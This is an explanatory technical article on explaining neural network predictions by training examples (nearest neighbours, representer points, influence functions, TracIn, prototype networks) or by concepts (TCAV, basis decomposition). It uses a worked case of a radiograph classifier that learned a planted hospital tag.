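# Explaining neural network predictions by examples or by concepts

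## What does it mean to explain a prediction by examples or by concepts?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of several classes, using a very large number of weights fitted to data during training. The output doesn't include reasons for the scores, and the research field of explainable AI tries to supply them. Two of the field's families of methods are example-based and concept-based. Example-based methods explain a prediction by particular training examples, or parts of them. Concept-based methods explain it by properties such as "striped" or "has a hospital tag", each tied to something measurable inside or outside the network. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, so most of the cases involve pictures.

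### One radiograph, explained twice

Radiologists judge how far a child's skeleton has matured from an X-ray of the hand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to do the same by sorting hand radiographs into five classes, from infancy to after puberty. Their training set held 12,282 labelled radiographs. For some networks, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images in the pre-puberty class. A network can do well on such data by relying on the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as reliant on the tag only if adding it to other images changed the prediction to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time.

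An auditor is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who inspects a model to decide whether it is fit for use. Suppose an auditor has one of the tampered networks and doesn't know about the tag. She is looking at a tagged radiograph that the network has classified as pre-puberty.

An example-based tool ranks the training images by how relevant they are to this prediction and shows her the highest-ranked ones. These probably carry the tag too, and she may notice it. But they also show hands of children of the right age, which is what she would hope to see from a network that works. If she had started from an untagged image of an older child, the tool would most likely have shown her untagged hands of older children, and she would not have seen the tag.

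A concept-based tool gives the auditor a list of concepts, each with a score. Adebayo and colleagues used the places a radiologist inspects, which are three rows of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. The tag is on the list only if the auditor thought of it beforehand and collected images that have one. The scores in this study apply to a whole class, but other methods produce a list for a single image. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one for a photograph that a network classed as a bedroom. It has 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. For the tagged radiograph, a good list would have "hospital tag" at the top with a large positive score, but if the auditor hadn't included that concept, the list would contain only bones.

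The tag is a spurious signal, meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If the task were to identify which hospital took the picture, the tag would be an excellent signal. Adebayo and colleagues accept that only someone who knows the domain can settle whether a signal is spurious. Other names for this phenomenon include shortcuts, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (Müller and Berens, 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*).

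This has also happened in practice without anyone pasting anything. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest radiographs from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of images and the other in 1.2%. Ranking the images by hospital system alone put a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it 86% of the time. Their networks could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. A network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on the same ranking measure with new images from the two systems, but 0.815 with images from a third. When the researchers resampled the data so that both systems had the same share of pneumonia, the drop at the third system disappeared.

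DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many COVID-19 detectors had been trained on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so they could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains and the left/right markers on X-rays among the known shortcuts. Drains are a treatment, so they mostly appear in X-rays of patients who have already been diagnosed.

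### Layers, vectors and directions

Both kinds of explanation usually use numbers computed inside the network. A network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces new ones. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is that input's activation vector. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer before the output turns the auditor's radiograph into (3, 1, 4).

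To compare it with a training image, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. This is the dot product. Against a training image A with the vector (2, 0, 5) it comes to 6 + 0 + 20 = 26, and against an image B with (4, 2, 0) it comes to 14, so A counts as the more similar. A function that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score in this way is a kernel. (Mathematicians ask for a little more, such as that the order of the inputs makes no difference.)

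Different kernels can rank the same examples differently. An image C with the vector (8, 8, 8) scores 64 on the dot product, far above A, mostly because its numbers are large. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so only their direction counts, and A ranks first again, at 0.95 against 0.91. The choice of kernel therefore changes which hand the auditor sees first. The ranking also depends on which layer the vectors come from. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) includes similarity between raw pixels purely as a baseline, since it uses no information about the model. Two hands laid on the plate at the same angle have similar pixels regardless of how the network processes them.

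A linear layer usually computes the class scores from the last activation vector. It has one list of weights per class, and the score of a class is the dot product of its weights with the activation vector, plus a constant. With weights (0.5, −1, 1) and a constant of −0.5, the pre-puberty score of the auditor's radiograph is 1.5 − 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4. The network scores the other four classes the same way and predicts the class with the highest score.

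A feature direction is a direction in the space of activation vectors that an analyst takes to represent one property. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes two common ways to find one. The first subtracts the average vector of images without the property from the average vector of images with it, then scales the result to length 1. The second trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the direction. Both methods require a probe dataset, which is a set of inputs labelled with concepts. If tagged images average (3, 1, 5) and untagged ones (3, 1, 1), the tag direction is (0, 0, 1), and the auditor's radiograph has a value of 4 along it. Because the final layer is linear, moving 1 further along this direction adds exactly 1 to the pre-puberty score. In a real network, the direction would rarely align with a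 single entry of the activation vector.

### A relation between two inputs, or a property of one

An example-based explanation relates a test case to a training case. Hanawa and colleagues score each pair with a function R(z, z′), where z is the test case and z′ is the training case, and the explanation is the training case with the highest score. The score may be a kernel, or it may be an influence function, which estimates how a prediction or its loss would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. Some methods go further and give every training example a weight for the test case, so that the weighted sum of the labels equals the prediction. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) calls this example attribution.

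A concept-based explanation begins with a claim about one input, without reference to any other. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The explanation then adds how much the concept pushed the output up or down. These two claims can fail separately. For example, a radiograph may show a fused growth plate, and the network may even register it, without the score depending on it.

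Explanations by example and by concept leave out different things. An example pairs two inputs without showing which shared feature made the model treat them as similar. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer supposes that the model matched them by colour when it actually used shape. The auditor with her row of young, tagged hands could make the same mistake. A concept names the shared feature, but someone has to supply the name, so features nobody named are left out. The row of hands includes the tag whether or not anyone thought of tags. Neither omission seems clearly worse than the other.

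The two kinds of explanation overlap somewhat. Poché and colleagues classify concepts under example-based explanation, because the easiest way to communicate a concept without a label is to show instances of it. Current practice supports this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and those directions have no names. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent judges such directions in a system for detecting collapsed lungs. For each direction, it receives the five training radiographs that activate it most, with the active area marked, and returns a score from 0 for core evidence of disease to 10 for clearly spurious. These examples show what the concept means but are not the reason for any particular patient's result, so an explanation that uses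 the concept is still a claim about a single input.

### Added afterwards or built in

An auditor normally receives a finished network, so she can only use post hoc tools, which analyse the network's outputs, activation vectors or training data without changing it. A designer can instead make the explanation part of the calculation. To explain predictions by examples, the designer can give the network prototypes, which are stored examples or image parts that the network compares with each new input to compute its output. To explain them by concepts, the designer can build a concept bottleneck model, which first computes a value for every concept on a fixed list and then computes the class from those values alone.

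Some methods fall between these approaches. Dong and colleagues pass activation vectors from a trained network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the closest training examples. They report no loss of accuracy, and the cited examples are exactly the ones that produced the prediction. But the prediction now comes from the nearest-neighbour classifier, so someone who has to approve the original network would not get an exact explanation of that network's predictions.

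Some researchers build explanations into the network because post hoc ones may not match what the network does. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem with a network in which one can trace each concept's contribution to the class score from any layer. *COMIX* (2025) also builds concepts into the decision and traces them back to training data. But *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. It notes that researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers with which a language model weighs the words of its input, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

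Explanations from concept bottlenecks can be incomplete. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes a variant that keeps its accuracy by passing the original activation vector to the final layer alongside the concept values, so the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. Even a strict bottleneck doesn't show how the model computed each concept value. A bottleneck trained on the tagged radiographs could plausibly learn to output "immature wrist" because of the tag.

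### Faithful and plausible

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) focuses on two qualities that writers on explanation tend to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used to reach its output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not the explanation is faithful or the model is right.

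Because the network relied on the tag in the radiograph, a radiologist could misjudge the concept tool's explanation in two ways. If the tool lists the wrist and the knuckles, the radiologist would find the list plausible even though it is wrong. If it lists the tag, the explanation is faithful, but a radiologist who has never seen such a failure might well conclude that the tool is broken.

Examples allow a third outcome, in which the ranking is entirely faithful but the auditor misreads it. The network does place these tagged hands close together, but she sees children of the same age and attributes the similarity to their bones. Improving the ranking would not correct her mistake.

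Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of how the model reached it, and believes the account. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would not need the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues avoid this problem by planting a fault in their network, so they know what it used. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

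### Three uses

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what the person using it wants to do. An explanation can help a doctor decide whether to accept a prediction about a single radiograph without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it because bad answers would come with silly-looking reasons, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

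Helping people predict what the model will do is a separate goal. Researchers test it by forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation, without access to the model, and guess the output. For concepts, *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, splits this task into guessing which concepts an input will activate and then guessing the output from those concepts. The goal of prediction favours short lists and rules that carry over to new cases, but it does not strictly require a correct account of what the model uses. As long as every pre-puberty image carries a tag and no other image does, a person who believes that the network relies on the bones will predict its output about as well as one who knows about the tag.

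The two people differ only when the tag and the bones conflict, for instance when the hospital sends its tagged images of teenagers. To find faults, an auditor has to find such cases before they occur, which requires an explanation that is faithful and also reveals more than the auditor already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues consider an engineer who receives a finished model and has never heard of the tag. With examples, she has to come across a tagged image and then notice what its neighbours share, while with concepts she has to think of testing for tags. A tag is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but Adebayo and colleagues also added a blur to the background of some images. The blur is on nobody's list of hand concepts and is much harder to spot in a row of radiographs.

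## How is a prediction traced to training examples?

The auditor can use several methods to find the training images behind the tagged radiograph's score, and they may well return different images. Some find images whose activation vectors are similar to the radiograph's. Others estimate how each image changed the weights during training. A prototype network compares the radiograph with stored pieces of training images as part of computing the score.

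### Nearest neighbours

The simplest method is a search. The auditor runs every training image through the network once and keeps the activation vector from one layer, often the last before the output. She does the same for the radiograph and ranks the training images by similarity. The dot product and the cosine are two ways to measure it. A third, which Hanawa and colleagues include, is the squared Euclidean distance with a minus sign in front:

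−‖f − fᵢ‖²

Here f is the activation vector of the radiograph, fᵢ is that of training image i, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

The radiograph had the vector (3, 1, 4) and image A had (2, 0, 5), so they differ by 1 in each entry and A scores −3. Image B, with (4, 2, 0), scores −18, and image C, with (8, 8, 8), scores −90. C ranks last by distance, although it ranked first by dot product. C's length times its cosine with the radiograph is about 12.6, so any training image whose vector is shorter than that has a smaller dot product with the radiograph than C does, even if it points in the same direction as the radiograph. Hanawa and colleagues derive this condition in general form, and it also applies to methods that take dot products of gradients instead of activation vectors.

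The search is cheap. After one pass over the training set, each new explanation needs one more pass through the network and a lookup.

A close neighbour shows only that the network produces similar numbers for the two images at this layer. The calculation doesn't use the training image's label, or even the fact that the network trained on it. The auditor could run the same search over radiographs from another hospital and get equally valid neighbours. So a close neighbour is no evidence that the network would have predicted anything different if it hadn't trained on that image.

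### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) assigns each training image a number so that the numbers add up to the score. It derives them from the way training sets the last layer's weights.

Take a single class and leave out the constant, so that its score is s = w · f, where w stands for the class's weights in the last layer. Suppose that training minimised the average loss over n images plus an L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², which grows with the squared size of the weights and so keeps them small. At a stationary point of this total, its slope is zero in every weight:

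(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢ + 2λw = 0

In this equation, gᵢ is the derivative of image i's loss with respect to its own score. The vector fᵢ appears because the score is w · fᵢ, so a small change in w changes the score in proportion to fᵢ. Solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ, with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training images' activation vectors. Taking the dot product of both sides with the activation vector f of a new input gives the result:

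s = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Each term is one training image's signed share of the score, and a training image together with its share is a representer point.

The derivation needs the penalty. Without it, the 2λw term disappears, and the equation only requires the losses' slopes to cancel out, which leaves w undetermined. Geometrically, w could have a component at right angles to every training activation vector. That component changes no training score, so minimizing the loss alone would not remove it, and it can remain from the network's random initial weights. It could still change the score of a new radiograph, and that part of the score could not be traced to any training image. The penalty shrinks this component to zero.

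A negative alpha means that similarity to the training image lowers the class score. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gᵢ is the probability the network gives the class for image i, minus 1 if the image has that label. So for the pre-puberty score, images labelled pre-puberty have positive alphas and all other images have negative ones. The worse the network fits an image, the larger the size of its alpha. A pre-puberty image that gets a probability of 0.6 for its class has forty times the alpha of one that gets 0.99.

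Yeh and colleagues call the two kinds of example excitatory and inhibitory, and the inhibitory ones can be informative. One of their networks classified 12 test photographs of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each of the four shows an antelope but is labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. A nearest-neighbour search might have found the same images, but it would not have shown that they lowered the antelope score.

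An auditor will rarely receive a network that meets the conditions exactly, because training usually stops before the slope reaches zero and may not have used a penalty. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the lower layers as they are and refit the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. Alpha then reflects the gap between the refitted and original outputs, instead of between the output and the label. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. Refitting took about 7 seconds, and each explanation after that took 0.1 seconds.

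Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) object in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that the refitted network is a different model, so its explanations may be unfaithful to the original. This could matter even though the two networks' outputs are so close, because networks can produce the same scores and still divide them differently among the training images. The more serious limit is probably that the sum leaves out each training image's effect on the lower layers. It is exact for the refitted last layer, but it takes the activation vectors as given, and every training image also helped to shape the layers that produce them.

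### Influence functions

A training image's influence on a prediction can be measured by deleting the image, training the network again and seeing how the prediction changes. Doing this for every image in the hand radiograph dataset would take 12,282 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a method from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s to estimate the change without retraining.

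Let θ stand for all the weights in the network, and suppose that training has found the minimum of the average loss. Now give one training example z a little extra weight, ε. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ. The slope at the old minimum was zero, so the slope at the new one is approximately HΔ + ε∇L(z), and this must be zero too. ∇L(z) is the gradient, meaning the list of derivatives of z's loss with respect to every weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Solving for Δ gives −εH⁻¹∇L(z). To find the effect on a test image, take the dot product with the gradient of its loss:

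influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −1/n times the influence. A negative influence means z was helpful, since giving it more weight would lower the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

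Koh and Liang show how influence differs from similarity with a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The influence formula contains the dot product of the training and test images' pixels, with two additions. One is a factor for training loss, which gives more influence to images the model fits badly. The other is H⁻¹, which gives an image more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that few other images constrain. With these additions, many training images of a 7 are harmful for classifying a test image of a 7, which no ranking by pixel similarity would show.

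The difference can be larger in a neural network. Koh and Liang retrained the top layer of an image classifier to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. For one photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that barely resembled it, even in the network's internal representation. A picture of a dog can help by teaching the network where the boundary of "fish" lies, but a viewer who expects similar images would find the result baffling.

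The difficulty is computing and inverting H. For a network with p weights, H has p² entries, and these two steps take on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹∇L(test) by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors, which doesn't require computing H itself. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They compute this approximation once per test image, then take its dot product with the gradient for each training image.

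The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. Koh and Liang tried the method on a small network of 2,616 weights that had not converged, after adding a constant to the Hessian so that the calculation would work. The predicted changes in loss from removing a training image had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps without the image, so the comparison tests predictions about small adjustments to one trained network, not about retraining from scratch.

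Even a perfect estimate would only measure the effect of removing one example at a time. Garima and colleagues point out that this works badly with copies or near copies, because deleting one changes almost nothing while the others remain. Similarly, if hundreds of pre-puberty images carry the hospital tag, no single image is responsible for the network's reliance on it, and each may have little influence. Koh and Liang leave open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all patients from one hospital, since their formula depends on the model changing little.

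### Following the loss through training

Garima and colleagues' own method, TracIn, uses the training run that actually took place. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few images. If each step used only one image, one could record how much the step lowered the loss on the test radiograph and credit that amount to the image. The credits for all training images would add up to the total fall in the test radiograph's loss over the whole run.

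This ideal version is impractical because the auditor must choose her test images before training begins, and because real training steps use batches of many images, with no obvious way to divide the credit among them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, also calls the assumption of one image per step unrealistic.

An approximation solves both problems. For a small step, the fall in the test loss is close to the step size η times the dot product of the loss gradients for the test image and the training image. If the dot product is positive, a step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image. For a batch, the credit splits into one such term per image. Garima and colleagues checked this approximation on a small network for handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

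To avoid replaying the whole run, they use only the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers commonly save at intervals during training:

TracInCP(z, test) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z) · ∇L(test), with both gradients taken at checkpoint k

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates early in training and the gradients are tiny late in training. For the digits network, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one. When the researchers used the method to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because a network learns some classes earlier than others.

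TracIn's proponents are training images with positive scores, and its opponents are those with negative scores. These terms don't always match "excitatory" and "inhibitory", because TracIn explains the loss while representer points explain a class score. The signs can differ when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the auditor's radiograph shows a teenager whom the network has classed as pre-puberty because of the tag, and that she measures the loss against the correct label. A tagged training image that pushed the network towards pre-puberty raised this loss, so TracIn lists it as an opponent. The same image is excitatory among the representer points for the pre-puberty score. If she measures the loss against the predicted label instead, the two lists should agree in sign.

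TracIn estimates whether training on one image, at particular points in the run, tended to lower or raise the loss on another. It doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the network were trained without the first image. TracIn credits near copies separately, so a few hundred tagged radiographs could all appear as strong proponents even if the network would have learned the tag from half of them.

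### A common form

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that these methods are closely related. In each, the score that links training image xᵢ to test input x is a product:

αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The weight αᵢ depends only on the training image, not the test input, and K is a kernel. Tsai and colleagues call any explanation of this form a generalized representer.

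Influence functions fit the form once one splits the training gradient in two. By the chain rule, the gradient of an image's loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, which is a single number, times the gradient of the score. The single number goes into αᵢ, and the rest goes into the kernel. (Tsai and colleagues explain the test input's score instead of its loss, so its gradient needs no splitting.)

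| Method | Weight αᵢ | Kernel K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representer points | Minus the loss derivative at the refitted network's score, divided by the penalty strength and n | Dot product of last-layer activation vectors |
| Influence functions | Minus the loss derivative at the original network's score | Dot product of score gradients, with H⁻¹ between them |
| TracIn with checkpoints | The same derivative at each checkpoint, times the step size | Dot product of score gradients at each checkpoint, summed over checkpoints |

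The kernels are closely related. If the score is w · f, its gradient with respect to the last-layer weights w is the activation vector f, so a dot product of activation vectors is a dot product of gradients that ignores all the lower layers. Using gradients from every layer gives the neural tangent kernel, and influence functions add a correction for how strongly the other training data constrain each weight.

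Tsai and colleagues also argue for this form from five properties that they think an explanation by training examples should have. One is that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. Another is that if examples A and B each affect their own predictions, and A has no effect on the prediction for B, then B should have no effect on the prediction for A. They prove that an explanation has all five properties exactly when it is a weight times a continuous, positive-definite kernel. The strength of this argument depends on whether one accepts the properties. The one about A and B seems natural for similarity but less so for influence, since it isn't obvious that influence should run both ways.

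The shares add up to the score only if the network's output can be written as a weighted sum of kernels over the training set. Otherwise, Tsai and colleagues fit the closest such sum. Even then, more than one set of weights αᵢ can produce the same function. For example, the hand radiograph set has more training images than a typical activation vector has entries, so many different sets of weights can produce the same w. The formula for αᵢ selects one of these sets. An auditor should therefore be careful with statements such as "this image accounts for 3% of the score", because another division of the same score could be just as exact.

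Because each score is a product, an image with a very large αᵢ or a very long gradient can rank near the top for almost any test input. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions selected the same few training images for test images of unrelated classes. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training images because such images have high losses and would appear in nearly every list. Using the cosine similarity of the gradients removes the effect of length, but the scores then no longer sum to a meaningful quantity.

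### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a prototype network called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 bird species.

Its first layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each with its own activation vector. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

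similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype of a head can match a head anywhere in the picture. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities.

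Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its early layers and its prototypes together. The last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Two extra terms in the loss draw each training image towards at least one prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any real image. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training image of the same species, which gives the prototype a picture people can look at. The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights. The designers can repeat these stages, but the early layers must stay fixed after the last replacement. Otherwise the stored vector would no longer be the one the network computes for that piece of the photograph.

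The designer has to train a new network. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same architectures without prototypes. Once the network is trained, explaining a prediction takes almost no extra work, because the similarities and weights are already available.

ProtoPNet's claim is stronger than that of the other methods in one respect, because the network really made the comparison cited, and that comparison's contribution to the score is the similarity times the weight. But the explanation begins at the grid, so it doesn't show why the early layers gave two image patches similar vectors, and a viewer can still mistake which feature they share. It also leaves out the thousands of training images that shaped those layers without supplying a prototype.

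### Access and scale

These methods differ in what an auditor needs access to, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classifies explanation methods partly by this requirement. Representer points need the training data and the network's internals. Influence functions also need second derivatives, and TracIn needs checkpoints from training. A developer can usually supply checkpoints, but an outside auditor who receives only the final weights can't recreate them.

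Network size is the other constraint. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and even a single gradient has a billion. Even for text classifiers with about 1.6 million weights, Tsai and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, because the full calculation was too large. This leaves out whatever the other layers learned from an example, and the last layer seems to be less informative for text than for images.

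Garima and colleagues reduce the memory and computation needed in another way. They multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which produces much shorter vectors whose dot products match those of the full gradients on average. For a network trained on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, they shortened the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers each. The vectors for all the photographs contain about 1.9 billion numbers in total, which fit in the memory of an ordinary server. They also suggest loading the vectors into software for fast approximate nearest-neighbour search, which would find the strongest proponents in the same way as it finds similar images, but using gradients instead of activation vectors.

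Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a running total of each example's weight during training. This removes the need for stored checkpoints, but the developer has to plan for it before training starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that TracIn still involves a trade-off, since it avoids inverting a matrix but its reliance on selected checkpoints may make its estimates less accurate.

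### Three claims behind one picture

Suppose a nearest-neighbour search, TracIn and a prototype network all show the auditor the same training image, a young hand with an MGH tag. She can justifiably conclude different things from the image depending on which method showed it to her.

The auditor learns from the nearest-neighbour search that the network represents the two radiographs alike. The image it finds may have had no effect on the network, for example if someone added a copy to the collection after training. She learns from TracIn that the image contributed to the weights in a way that affected this prediction, even though the network may represent it quite differently, as with the dogs that helped to classify a fish. Influence functions also concern contribution, but they describe what would happen if the image had less weight in training. Representer points combine similarity and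 contribution, so an image may rank high because it closely resembles the radiograph or because its alpha is large. The auditor has to look at the two factors separately to know which.

She learns from the prototype network that it compared part of her radiograph with part of this image and added the result to the score. The network compares every input with every prototype, so this comparison matters only if both the similarity and the weight are large.

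The three claims also need different checks. To test whether the image contributed to the weights, the auditor would have to remove it, perhaps along with its near copies, and retrain the network. To test whether the network represents two images alike, she only needs to compare their activation vectors. With the prototype network, she can set the weights of that prototype to zero and immediately see how far the pre-puberty score falls.

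## How is a prediction broken down into concepts?

A person can choose the concepts for an explanation in advance, or an algorithm can search the network's activation vectors for recurring patterns that a person then names.

### Testing a chosen concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user picks. If the auditor suspects the hospital tag, she collects some images with a tag and a set of random images. She runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations at that layer. The classifier's weights give the direction for the tag, called the concept activation vector. The images don't have to come from the training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues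 used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The auditor then takes a radiograph with activation vector f and calculates how fast the class score would change if f moved a tiny step in the concept's direction v:

S = ∇h(f) · v

The function h represents the remaining layers, which turn f into the pre-puberty score, and v has length 1. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that a small step towards "tagged" raises the pre-puberty score for nine in ten pre-puberty radiographs.

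The size of S doesn't affect the TCAV score. This matters most at the last layer before the output, where h is linear and its gradient is the same list of class weights for every image. With the weights (0.5, −1, 1) and the tag direction (0, 0, 1) from the earlier example, S is 1 for every radiograph, so the TCAV score is 1. If the tag's weight were 0.001, the TCAV score would still be 1. Scores between 0 and 1 only arise in earlier layers, where the gradient varies from image to image. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account.

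Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and check whether the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. For the zebra class, "dotted" had a high score at one layer but failed this test. The test can detect directions that depend on the choice of random images but not flaws in the concept images, because every repetition uses the same concept images. If the auditor's tagged images all happened to show small hands, the direction would consistently mix tags with small hands.

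She can look for such a mixture by sorting other images by their similarity to the direction. When Kim and colleagues did this with pictures of stripes and a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, so the direction may partly stand for business suits. For closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, they suggest training the classifier to separate one from the other instead of from random images.

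TCAV can help explain errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance for grade 1.

They also planted a clue much like the hospital tag. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that named the class, and varied how reliable the captions were from network to network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

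### Splitting the class weights

TCAV scores for different concepts don't add up to anything, because each comes from a separate test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divide a class score among many concepts at once. Their method, IBD for short, starts from the class's weights in the last layer and writes them as a sum:

w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

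Each q is a concept direction, which comes from a classifier trained to detect the concept in labelled images. Each s is a positive coefficient, and r is the residual, the part that the concepts don't cover. The method adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual. Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients because people find the absence of a concept harder to understand as a reason.

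Taking the dot product of both sides with an activation vector f divides the score, apart from the constant, in the same way:

w · f = s₁(q₁ · f) + … + sₙ(qₙ · f) + r · f

Suppose the auditor has directions for "tag", (0, 0, 1), and "young wrist", (1, 0, 0). The class weights (0.5, −1, 1) are then the sum of 1 times the tag direction, 0.5 times the wrist direction and a residual of (0, −1, 0). For her radiograph, with the vector (3, 1, 4), the tag contributes 4, the wrist 1.5, the residual −1 and the constant −0.5, which add up to the score of 4.

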